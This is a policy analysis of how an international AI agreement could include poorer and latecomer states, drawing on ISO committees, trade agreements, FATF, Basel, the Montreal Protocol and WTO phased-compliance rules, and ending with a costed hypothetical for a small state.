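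Fewer than one in ten of the nearly 80 economies in the World Bank's two lowest income groups had a vote. An ISO draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, so if only those 41 members voted, eleven could stop it. Thirteen of the 41 were outside the high-income group, enough to block a draft if they voted together. But members such as China and Rwanda may object to different things, and blocking a draft does not by itself produce a better one.

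### Who does the drafting

Most of the people who organise the committee's work come from rich countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, listed an American chair and an American committee manager. People from high-income countries held eleven of the thirteen posts for conveners, who run the working groups. The other two conveners came from China and South Africa. The chair has led the committee since it was founded, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027.

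The editors of the early standards were a similar group. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for eleven projects, four of them led from the United Kingdom, two each from Germany and France, and one each from Japan, China and India. A German editor was responsible for the standard on AI concepts and terminology, which later standards can build on. The nationality of conveners and editors indicates which countries can spare experts for years of unpaid drafting. It does not prove bias, since conveners and editors are supposed to serve the whole committee.

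A country can also make little use of its vote. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* begins with four people in the group on foundational standards. One had confirmed an interest in contributing, and the other three, who had offered to work on particular standards, are marked "No further response". Four people are a small sample, but India has far more AI specialists than most developing countries, which may find it even harder to contribute.

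The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reported that it had published requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and had begun projects on testing, incident reporting and conformity assessment. An AI agreement would need to cover these same matters, so much of the vocabulary may already exist when diplomats negotiate the hypothetical agreement.

Moving this work to a body with wider membership also has drawbacks. ITU has 194 member states, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes criticism that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals. The paper also notes that some major American companies have dropped out. A government could gain an equal voice at ITU while leading developers follow standards written elsewhere.

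### Which states supply the wording of trade agreements

Rules that affect AI also spread through trade agreements. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 such agreements, which bind 50 countries. About three-quarters of the world's countries were in none of them, including most of South Asia and the Middle East and every African country except Mauritius.

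Each agreement could earn up to 15 points on each of five topics, with up to five for the form of the clause (from a footnote to a whole chapter), five for its place in the agreement (from a side agreement to a dedicated section), and five for the strength of the commitment (from mere recognition to an enforceable duty). The average agreement scored 30 out of a possible 75.

| Topic | Agreements that cover it | Average strength of commitment, out of 5 |
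|---|---|---|
| Data flows across borders | 16 | 3.9 |
| Data privacy | 12 | 4.3 |
| Where data and computing must be located | 7 | 5.0 |
| Open government data | 4 | 5.0 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 1 | 2.0 |

Most of these clauses govern data and don't directly govern AI systems. The coding is also inconsistent in places. The scale gives four points to a promise that a party "shall endeavour" to do something, but the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement's promise on government data received five, although it uses those words.

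To identify rule-makers, Khorana and Mahate added up the scores of every agreement a country had signed by 2024 and measured how fast its total was growing. They classed countries in the top quarter on both measures as rule-makers and all others as rule-takers. Japan had the highest total, followed by Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Singapore and Mexico. Of the 24 parties, the United States ranked eighth and the EU thirteenth.

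These totals count what each country signed, whether or not it helped write it. The United Kingdom gets credit for the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, although it joined in 2024 and accepted a text that others had negotiated. US officials led much of the drafting, but the United States gets no credit because it withdrew in 2017. Khorana and Mahate also place the rule-makers mainly in the "Anglo-Pacific" countries and Europe in one passage, and mainly in Europe and Asia in another.

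The study's comparison of the wording is stronger evidence that states copy one another. Seven agreements have clauses on where computing takes place, and the study quotes five with the same wording, starting with the CPTPP in 2018. The clause bars a government from requiring companies to use computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. A state that accepted it for commercial reasons might later find it harder to insist that large training runs take place where its inspectors can see them, though such agreements usually allow exceptions for legitimate public policy.

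Khorana and Mahate warn that latecomers can be locked into terms they lack the power to change. But in one agreement in their sample, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which Southeast Asian states negotiated with China, Japan and others, footnotes let each government judge for itself whether a public policy makes an exception necessary. Cautious states obtained that freedom because they helped negotiate the text. That freedom also weakened the rule for everyone, which would matter more for a compute limit than for a clause on data storage.

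### How standards on money laundering and bank capital spread

A small group can write rules that most countries later accept. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and its 16 original members issued forty recommendations against money laundering the following year. The FATF now has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

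Jurisdictions outside the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted its rules because of pressure as well as persuasion. In 2000 and 2001 FATF named 23 non-members as uncooperative. All of them had left the list by October 2006 after changing their laws or practices. Russia became a full member three years after it was listed, but that route was hardly open to Nauru or Dominica.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that being placed on FATF's grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, based on data from 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The list may not explain the whole fall, because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors. FATF has acknowledged that banks sometimes respond to its standards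 by dropping whole groups of customers. In 2024 it changed its criteria so that fewer of the poorest countries would come under review for listing.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974 with central banks and regulators from a small group of rich countries. Its 1988 accord called for international banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their loans, weighted by risk. The accord had no legal force, yet more than a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of it.

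The risk weights favoured the countries that wrote them and their fellow members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states. Loans to OECD governments generally had a weight of zero, while foreign-currency loans to other governments had a weight of 100 per cent. A bank therefore needed no capital for a $100 million loan to an OECD government, but $8 million for a foreign-currency loan of the same size to a government outside the OECD, even if that government was the safer borrower. The committee dropped the distinction in its 2004 accord, when it still had only 13 member countries. It admitted China, India, Brazil and others in 2009, which gave them a part in writing the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis. South Africa is still its only African member.

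Countries would probably face less pressure to adopt AI standards than to adopt FATF's. Almost every country needs foreign banks, and those banks check FATF's lists, whereas a government with few AI exports could ignore a testing standard for some time. Control over chips or cloud services could create similar pressure. The OECD weights are a closer parallel, because an AI agreement could build the same kind of advantage into a list of countries whose laboratories count as trustworthy.

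### Three ways to use the AI safety institutes

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three ways for the institutes to help write standards and rated each on speed of response, legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | A suitable subject |
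|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and methods |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements. The mark for expertise is low because the committee's members are general standards bodies, which consult companies at home and may repeat those companies' views. Institutes could advise them as a public counterweight to the companies. The mark for legitimacy is high because membership is broad, but it gives little weight to who leads the drafting.

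The paper recommends using the models together, and suggests that the Seoul group could submit its finished standards to the ISO and IEC committee. This would combine speed with wide approval. It would also give the founders an advantage again, because ISO's fast-track procedure lets an existing standard skip the early drafting stages and go to a vote. Rwanda could comment and vote, but eleven richer governments would already have agreed on the text.

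The institutes have since moved away from the common role described in the paper. They formed an international network in November 2024, with Kenya as the only member from outside the high-income group. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. This task brings the center closer to standard-setting but makes it less plausible as a protector of other countries' interests.

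China announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The two governments' talks on sharing test methods resemble the second model, though senior politicians have led them. Despite its reputation for slowness, the global committee gained ten voting members in the year to September 2025.

### Giving latecomers a say

**Observer seats** require the founders to give up the least. They let a government see drafts early, learn the arguments and object before a text is final. FATF has begun inviting a few countries from its regional bodies to attend as guests. An observer can still lose every argument. The seat is also worth little to a government that cannot afford to send an expert. In the invented agreement, observers would gain more if the founders had to publish an answer to each objection.

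**Regional seats** give a shared vote to states that have no seat of their own. The African Union has had one at the G20 since 2023. A single delegate has to speak for governments that disagree. Egypt might want access to chips, while Rwanda might care more about tests in local languages. A regional seat therefore needs a procedure for settling the region's position beforehand, and it works best where a regional organisation already has one. It suits a technical committee, which makes many small decisions, better than a vote on whether to cap training runs.

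**Scheduled renegotiation** gives newcomers a date on which to reopen the text. Khorana and Mahate recommend using review clauses more systematically, but a date alone may achieve nothing, because states that like the existing text can wait. The WTO's intellectual property agreement called for a review in 1999 of its rule on patents for plants and animals. Members started the review but have never agreed on a change, so the original rule still applies.

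Letting the whole text expire would remove the founders' advantage but could end the agreement, as happened to the moratorium on digital customs duties. Letting only the founders' privileges expire would be safer. For instance, the founders might choose the chair of the testing committee for the first five years and lose that right unless two-thirds of all members renewed it. The safety duties would stay in force throughout.

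**Voting rules** affect how well the other remedies work. If amendments need a two-thirds majority, the twelve founders could block any amendment in a group of thirty, since eleven votes against are enough. Once membership reached 36, the 24 newcomers could pass amendments without the founders' support. Founders who foresee this may slow admissions or give themselves a permanent veto, like the one Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the United States and China.

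Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds them all. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the large industrial economies. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could impose tighter limits on the other.

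The original formula would work badly for compute, because a rule based on half the world's total would give the United States a veto by itself. Requiring separate majorities among states with large computing capacity and among the others would protect both groups without giving any one country a veto, provided that the first group had at least three members. If the first group included only the United States and China, either could block a change.

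The ozone parties changed their voting rule before China and India, whose consumption was expected to grow rapidly, had joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had also agreed to help pay for compliance. Both had leverage because the treaty could fail without them. A small state with few chips has no such leverage alone, so its best chance of a fair voting rule is to negotiate as part of a bloc before it joins, or to get the rule written into the founding text.

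## How countries with little money, staff or compute can take part

A government may win a vote on the rules but be unable to carry them out. For example, a ministry with six people working on AI may support a common testing method but have nobody who can run a test. An agreement can keep such a state as a member, still bound by the rules, by giving it more time or paying for what it lacks. Customs and ozone treaties have done both, and their records show how much help arrived and how long governments took to comply.

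### What each kind of agreement requires

The help a state needs depends on the duty. The table applies to a state with no frontier developers.

| Capacity | Common testing standard | Incident reporting | Compute reporting or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | Engineers who can attend technical committees for years | A few diplomats | A few diplomats with security advice |
| Writing law | A rule that models need a certificate before sale | A duty on companies to report | Powers to register and inspect data centres |
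| Testing systems | Foreign laboratories can do most of it, but may not cover local languages | Some expertise in finding causes | None |
| Supervising data centres | None | None | Inspectors, if the state hosts a large centre |
| Access to compute | Some, if the state runs its own tests | None | None, though the state may ask for it in return for joining |

Under a standards agreement, a country can protect its consumers without building a laboratory if it accepts certificates from approved laboratories abroad. It will still want some testers of its own, because a foreign laboratory may know little about how people in that country use a model.

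A compute agreement costs a state with few resources almost nothing until someone builds a large data centre there. The state then needs inspectors quickly. States that chips pass through also need customs officers who can trace shipments, even if nobody there trains a model.

### The Trade Facilitation Agreement's three categories

The WTO's customs treaty, the Trade Facilitation Agreement, is a single package with phased duties, and developing countries decide for themselves when most of theirs begin. Their timetable works as follows:

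1. Each developing country sorts the agreement's main provisions into categories A, B and C. Other members do not have to approve its choices.
2. Category A duties begin when the agreement enters into force. The least-developed countries get an extra year, as tralac's *An update on the implementation of the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2019) explains.
3. For Category B, the government needs only time, and it sets the date.
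4. For Category C, it needs time and outside help. It lists the help it wants, looks for a donor and then sets a final date.
5. A government that expects to miss a date asks for an extension at least 120 days beforehand, or 90 days for a least-developed country. According to the WTO's *Extension of implementation dates*, it must propose a new date and give reasons. The first extension is automatic if it is no longer than 18 months, or three years for a least-developed country.
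6. If a government still lacks the capacity for a Category C duty, independent experts examine the case and advise the members.

According to the International Trade Centre (ITC), which is run by the UN and the WTO, the rule makes some duties binding only after a country has received the help it requires. That condition changes what a donor gains by paying. In the earlier example, when poor state S adopted a standard, rich state N gained 6 and S lost 2. When N paid into a fund, N lost 4 and S gained 5. The fund can now represent the help that S needs.

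| When S's duty begins | If N pays | If N does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | N gains 2, S gains 3 | N gains 6, S loses 2 |
| Only once help arrives | N gains 2, S gains 3 | Neither gains anything |

If the duty of a poorer state, S, begins on a fixed date, a rich state, N, does best by breaking its promise to pay for help. Starting the duty only once S has received the help makes it best for N to keep its promise. But if N already has a standards agreement with other rich states, it gains too little from S's entry to pay for the help, and S's duty will never begin.

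### How far members have carried out the customs reforms

By February 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the agreement, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). The WTO's *Implementation commitments dashboard* gives the share of commitments that members should have carried out by 2 November 2026. The table compares those rates with WTO figures for 16 April 2025.

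| Members | April 2025 | November 2026 | Scheduled by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| Developing countries | 86.1% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Least-developed countries | 58.6% | 72.3% | 87.3% |

The rate for the least-developed countries was 24.7 per cent in May 2019, according to the Enhanced Integrated Framework (2019), an aid programme for those countries. Based on the dates notified by April 2025, the rate was due to reach 72.0 per cent by the end of 2026, and the group passed that figure two months early.

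These rates have a serious weakness, however. The WTO's *How do we calculate the rate of implementation commitments?* explains that they are based on the dates governments notify, including provisional dates where no final one exists. A commitment can therefore count as implemented just because its date has arrived. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, compared the official rates with detailed assessments in 26 developing and least-developed countries. Its *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) reports that the level of implementation differed for 89 per cent of commitments. In 77 per cent of cases, countries had done less than they had notified. The 26 countries all had UNCTAD reform trackers, so they may not be typical.

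The WTO does not split its headline rates by category. On the same date-based measure, Category A should be complete, because its last general deadline passed in February 2018. The unfinished work is mostly in Category C. A WTO (2025) notice lists 240 Category C measures due from 54 members in 2026 and 2027, compared with 78 Category B measures from 22 members. According to eTrade for all, some Category C dates are as late as the 2040s. WTO data show that Kenya put only 7.6 per cent of its commitments in Category A and that its Category C dates run to 2033.

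Governments have often asked for more time. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) reports that 52 members had sought extensions for 386 measures by June, apparently more than once in many cases. About three-quarters of the requests made by February concerned Category C. Governments most often postponed the "single window", one place where a trader can submit every document for a shipment. It requires several agencies to share a computer system, much as an AI incident register would.

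However, 23 members carried out 159 measures an average of 20 months early. Almost exactly half of those measures were in Category C, so governments do not always use that category to avoid work.

The WTO secretariat's figures on assistance are less encouraging. Of 1,144 Category C measures, 26 per cent had a donor arrangement, 13 per cent had none, and governments had carried out another 3 per cent with their own money. The secretariat did not know whether a donor was involved in the remaining 58 per cent. UNCTAD found that support for trade facilitation had declined over five years. In October 2026 several groups of developing countries worried about the future of the facility that helps members find assistance, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026).

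Asking for help also takes staff. By the deadline in February 2019, only three of the 36 least-developed countries in the WTO had said what support they needed to meet their Category C commitments. An AI agreement could avoid some of that delay by paying for a needs assessment before a state joins.

Customs reform can benefit the country that does it, and a finance minister can see the return in faster shipments. eTrade for all credits the agreement with cutting trade costs by an average of 1 to 4 per cent and increasing trade by more than $230 billion, with developing and least-developed countries gaining most. Inspecting a data centre brings no comparable income, so a government would have less reason to finish that work without outside money. An AI agreement could therefore use the same categories, but countries would probably complete a smaller share of their commitments.

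### The Montreal Protocol's grace period and fund

The 1987 ozone treaty gave developing countries a common delay instead of letting each choose its own. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years. With limited exceptions, rich countries had to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

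In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a Multilateral Fund. Rich parties pay into it in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, which depend largely on national income. The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new machinery anyway. If ordinary machines cost $900,000 and ozone-safe ones cost $1.2 million, the fund can pay the $300,000 difference. It also pays for training, surveys and government ozone offices.

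Seven developing and seven richer countries sit on the committee that approves the money. If help is inadequate, a developing country can tell the other parties that it cannot comply, and they must consider what to do before starting any procedure against it. The duty to comply depends less on aid than it does under Category C, because the parties decide the outcome.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The fund now also supports the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the climate-warming gases that replaced many of those substances. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023. The fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries,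 or about $1.9 million each on average.

The next round of funding will be smaller. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of that is new, and the other $335 million is carried over, which suggests that projects as well as donors had been moving slowly. The previous three-year sum was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported, so the package covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, though the secretariat calls it adequate.

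The fund's regular contributions, shared committee and payment for national offices would suit AI. Its rule on extra costs is harder to copy, because a factory owner would have bought some machine anyway, while a government with no AI testers would be paying for an entirely new service. A sum of $1.9 million could help establish a small regulator, but it would not give a country's researchers much computing power. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, it would buy about 60 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

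Funding does not guarantee accurate reports either. Atmospheric scientists have found a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but measuring the air would not reveal an unreported AI training run.

### What Article 20 of the e-commerce agreement promises

The WTO electronic commerce agreement lets a developing or least-developed country postpone any provisions it needs to for up to five years, if it lists them on the day it joins. The country can extend this period by up to two years if it notifies the other parties at least 120 days before the first period ends and explains what remains to be done. The parties' committee takes note of the extension but cannot refuse it.

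The delay begins when the agreement enters into force for that country, so a country that joins late still gets the full period, unlike governments that accepted the original WTO agreement late. During the delay, other parties cannot bring a dispute against a developing country over a provision it has listed. For seven years, they cannot bring any dispute under the agreement against a least-developed country, whether or not it has listed any provisions.

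The promises of help are much weaker. Assistance "should be provided", and richer parties "agree to facilitate" it "on mutually agreed terms". They are "encouraged" to help with needs assessments. No party has to pay a particular sum, and a donor that offers nothing can say that it never reached agreed terms. Richer parties must, however, describe their aid programmes to the committee. The committee must discuss the help at least once a year, including whether any country is receiving too little.

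Even if no help comes, the duty begins within seven years. A government must also list its provisions on the day it joins, so a small ministry that overlooks a difficult one cannot add it later.

| | Category C of the customs agreement | Montreal Protocol | Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the delay | The state itself | The treaty | The state, within a limit |
| Length | Until the state's chosen date, after help | Ten years in the original text | Five years, plus two |
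| Who pays | Donors that agree to | Rich parties, by a set formula | Donors that agree to |
| If no help arrives | The duty does not begin | The parties decide what to do | The duty begins anyway |

Article 20 carries over to AI most directly. But seven years without help may be enough time to meet the agreement's many "endeavour" clauses and far too little to build a testing service.

### Sorting twelve duties with six officials

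Suppose S joins the invented AI agreement under the customs method. S has six officials, no test laboratory and no large data centre. The agreement's three chapters, on testing, incidents and compute, contain twelve duties. The table gives an invented estimate of the full-time posts each duty would need.

| Duty | Posts | Category and date |
|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for other members | 0.25 | A |
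| Publish its rules on AI | 0.25 | A |
| Pass on serious incidents it learns of within thirty days | 1 | A |
| Accept certificates from approved laboratories | 0.5 | A |
| Report training runs above the compute threshold | 0.5 | A |
| Require companies to report incidents | 1 | B, year two |
| Keep a register of large data centres | 1 | B, year two |
| Require a certificate before a model goes on sale | 1 | B, year three |
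| Make data centres identify customers who rent large amounts of compute | 0.5 | B, year three |
| Test models in national languages | 4 | C, after access to a laboratory |
| Inspect data centres | 3 | C, after training |
| Investigate the causes of serious incidents | 2 | C, after training |

Category A takes 2.5 of S's six full-time posts, which leaves 3.5 to draft the laws for Category B. Once those laws are in force, enforcing them takes the same 3.5 posts, so no one is free for Category C, which would need nine more. If all twelve duties began on the first day, S would need 15 people and would break some of the rules even if it wanted to comply.

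If the reporting threshold is high, S can put compute reporting in Category A, because it has nothing to report and its electricity company would know of any data centre large enough to count. A threshold low enough to cover 16 chips in an office would require inspectors, so reporting would then belong in Category C.

Recognising other members' tests saves S the most money. If a laboratory costs $3 million a year and a foreign one charges $200,000 per test, S's own laboratory is cheaper only if it tests more than 15 models a year. If S's companies release two models a year, buying the tests costs $400,000. Sharing a laboratory with similar states saves money only if enough of them join. Five states would run ten tests a year at $300,000 each, which is more than the foreign price, while eight states would pay $187,500 per test.

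A regional laboratory could be worth paying more for if it tested what foreign laboratories neglect. States in East Africa, for instance, could share the cost of testing models in Swahili. This would also keep trained engineers in the region, and they could later argue for changes to the common method.

### What AI bodies offer so far

No existing AI agreement is known to require rich members to pay for poorer members' compliance. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary global fund for AI capacity, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the new money that donors under the Montreal Protocol on ozone have just agreed to provide over three years. But the target is not binding, and a voluntary fund would lack the protocol's formula for sharing the cost.

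China's WAICO aims to widen access to AI, but its members have no known duty to pay for it. Sesona Mdlokovana of BRICS+ Consulting Group argued in The Zimbabwe Mail that WAICO's success depends on providing infrastructure, skills and investment, not just symbolism. He added that many African countries lack computing capacity and skilled staff, and that governments have carried out their national AI strategies unevenly.

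African governments have plans to pool resources but less money to carry them out. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024, and a declaration at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed an Africa AI fund with a target of $60 billion in public, private and charitable money. By contrast, Current AI, a partnership that governments and foundations launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, started with $400 million in commitments. It supports public-interest AI projects such as open tools and data, so its money would not necessarily reach a regulator trying to meet treaty duties.

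Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a regional AI safety network in October 2025. The network could let Laos or Cambodia get help from testers in Singapore, but sharing expertise would not give them a right to have a model tested.

Shared testing has advanced further in the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 Kenya's representatives joined several institutes in testing models in ten languages, including Swahili. Kenya gained experience of the methods without building a laboratory on the scale of Britain's. However, these exercises compare testing methods and do not oblige any regulator to accept another's results. S would need such an obligation in place before it could rely on certificates from abroad.

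### Whether delays become permanent

The customs record partly supports critics of phased duties. Even if they meet their governments' own dates, the least-developed countries will have completed only 94.6 per cent of their commitments by 2050, and UNCTAD's checks suggest that real progress is slower. A state can also put a duty in Category C because it dislikes the duty, then make little effort to find the help it is waiting for.

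Fixed deadlines do not ensure that countries comply on time. Finger found that in 2000 many developing countries were already missing the deadlines in earlier WTO agreements. Under the customs agreement, other members at least know which duties a state has postponed and what it says it needs to carry them out.

Drafters could make a delay harder to abuse by having independent assessors check both the state's progress and the donor's. If the donor had offered suitable help and the state had refused it, the duty would begin on a fixed date. If no donor had come forward, the delay would continue and a common fund would take over the request. This fallback matters most for states whose compliance benefits no particular donor.

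### Whether aid buys alignment

Donors who choose whom to help can favour governments that support them or duties that suit their own companies. This danger may be greater in AI than in customs work. If S's testers train on American software and its researchers use donated American computing time, S will find it costly to adopt a Chinese testing method later. The same would apply to an American method if S had started with Chinese tools. Mdlokovana warned that African countries could be caught between technological systems with different standards.

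A donor may reasonably insist that S spend the money on the duty it has accepted. The donor is less justified in making the aid depend on which companies S buys from or which other agreements S joins. The Multilateral Fund limits such conditions because donors pay into a common pool and recipients hold half the seats on the committee that spends it. An AI fund could copy that structure. S could then take help without choosing a side, though rich governments might contribute less to a pool they do not control.

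### Duties that should not wait

Drafters should not let states postpone every duty. If a state postpones a safety duty, a developer may move a dangerous training run there, whereas a delayed customs reform mainly slows trade.

The Montreal Protocol limited this risk by offering the grace period only to countries that used little of the controlled chemicals per person. A similar limit would be useful for AI, but it should apply to the largest cluster in the country rather than to compute per person. A country of 100 million people could host an enormous data centre and still have little compute per person, and one cluster may be enough to train a dangerous model.

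Under such a rule, S could postpone inspections while it had no large data centre. If a foreign company began building one, the delay would end before the centre opened. S would still have no inspectors, so the agreement would have to supply them, and S's officials would work alongside them until ready to take over.

Other members would have a strong reason to pay for those inspectors because they would share the danger, but much less reason to pay for tests in S's languages. Under a compute agreement, states that host data centres may therefore get money quickly, while states with no chips still need a fund with compulsory contributions to carry out the rest.
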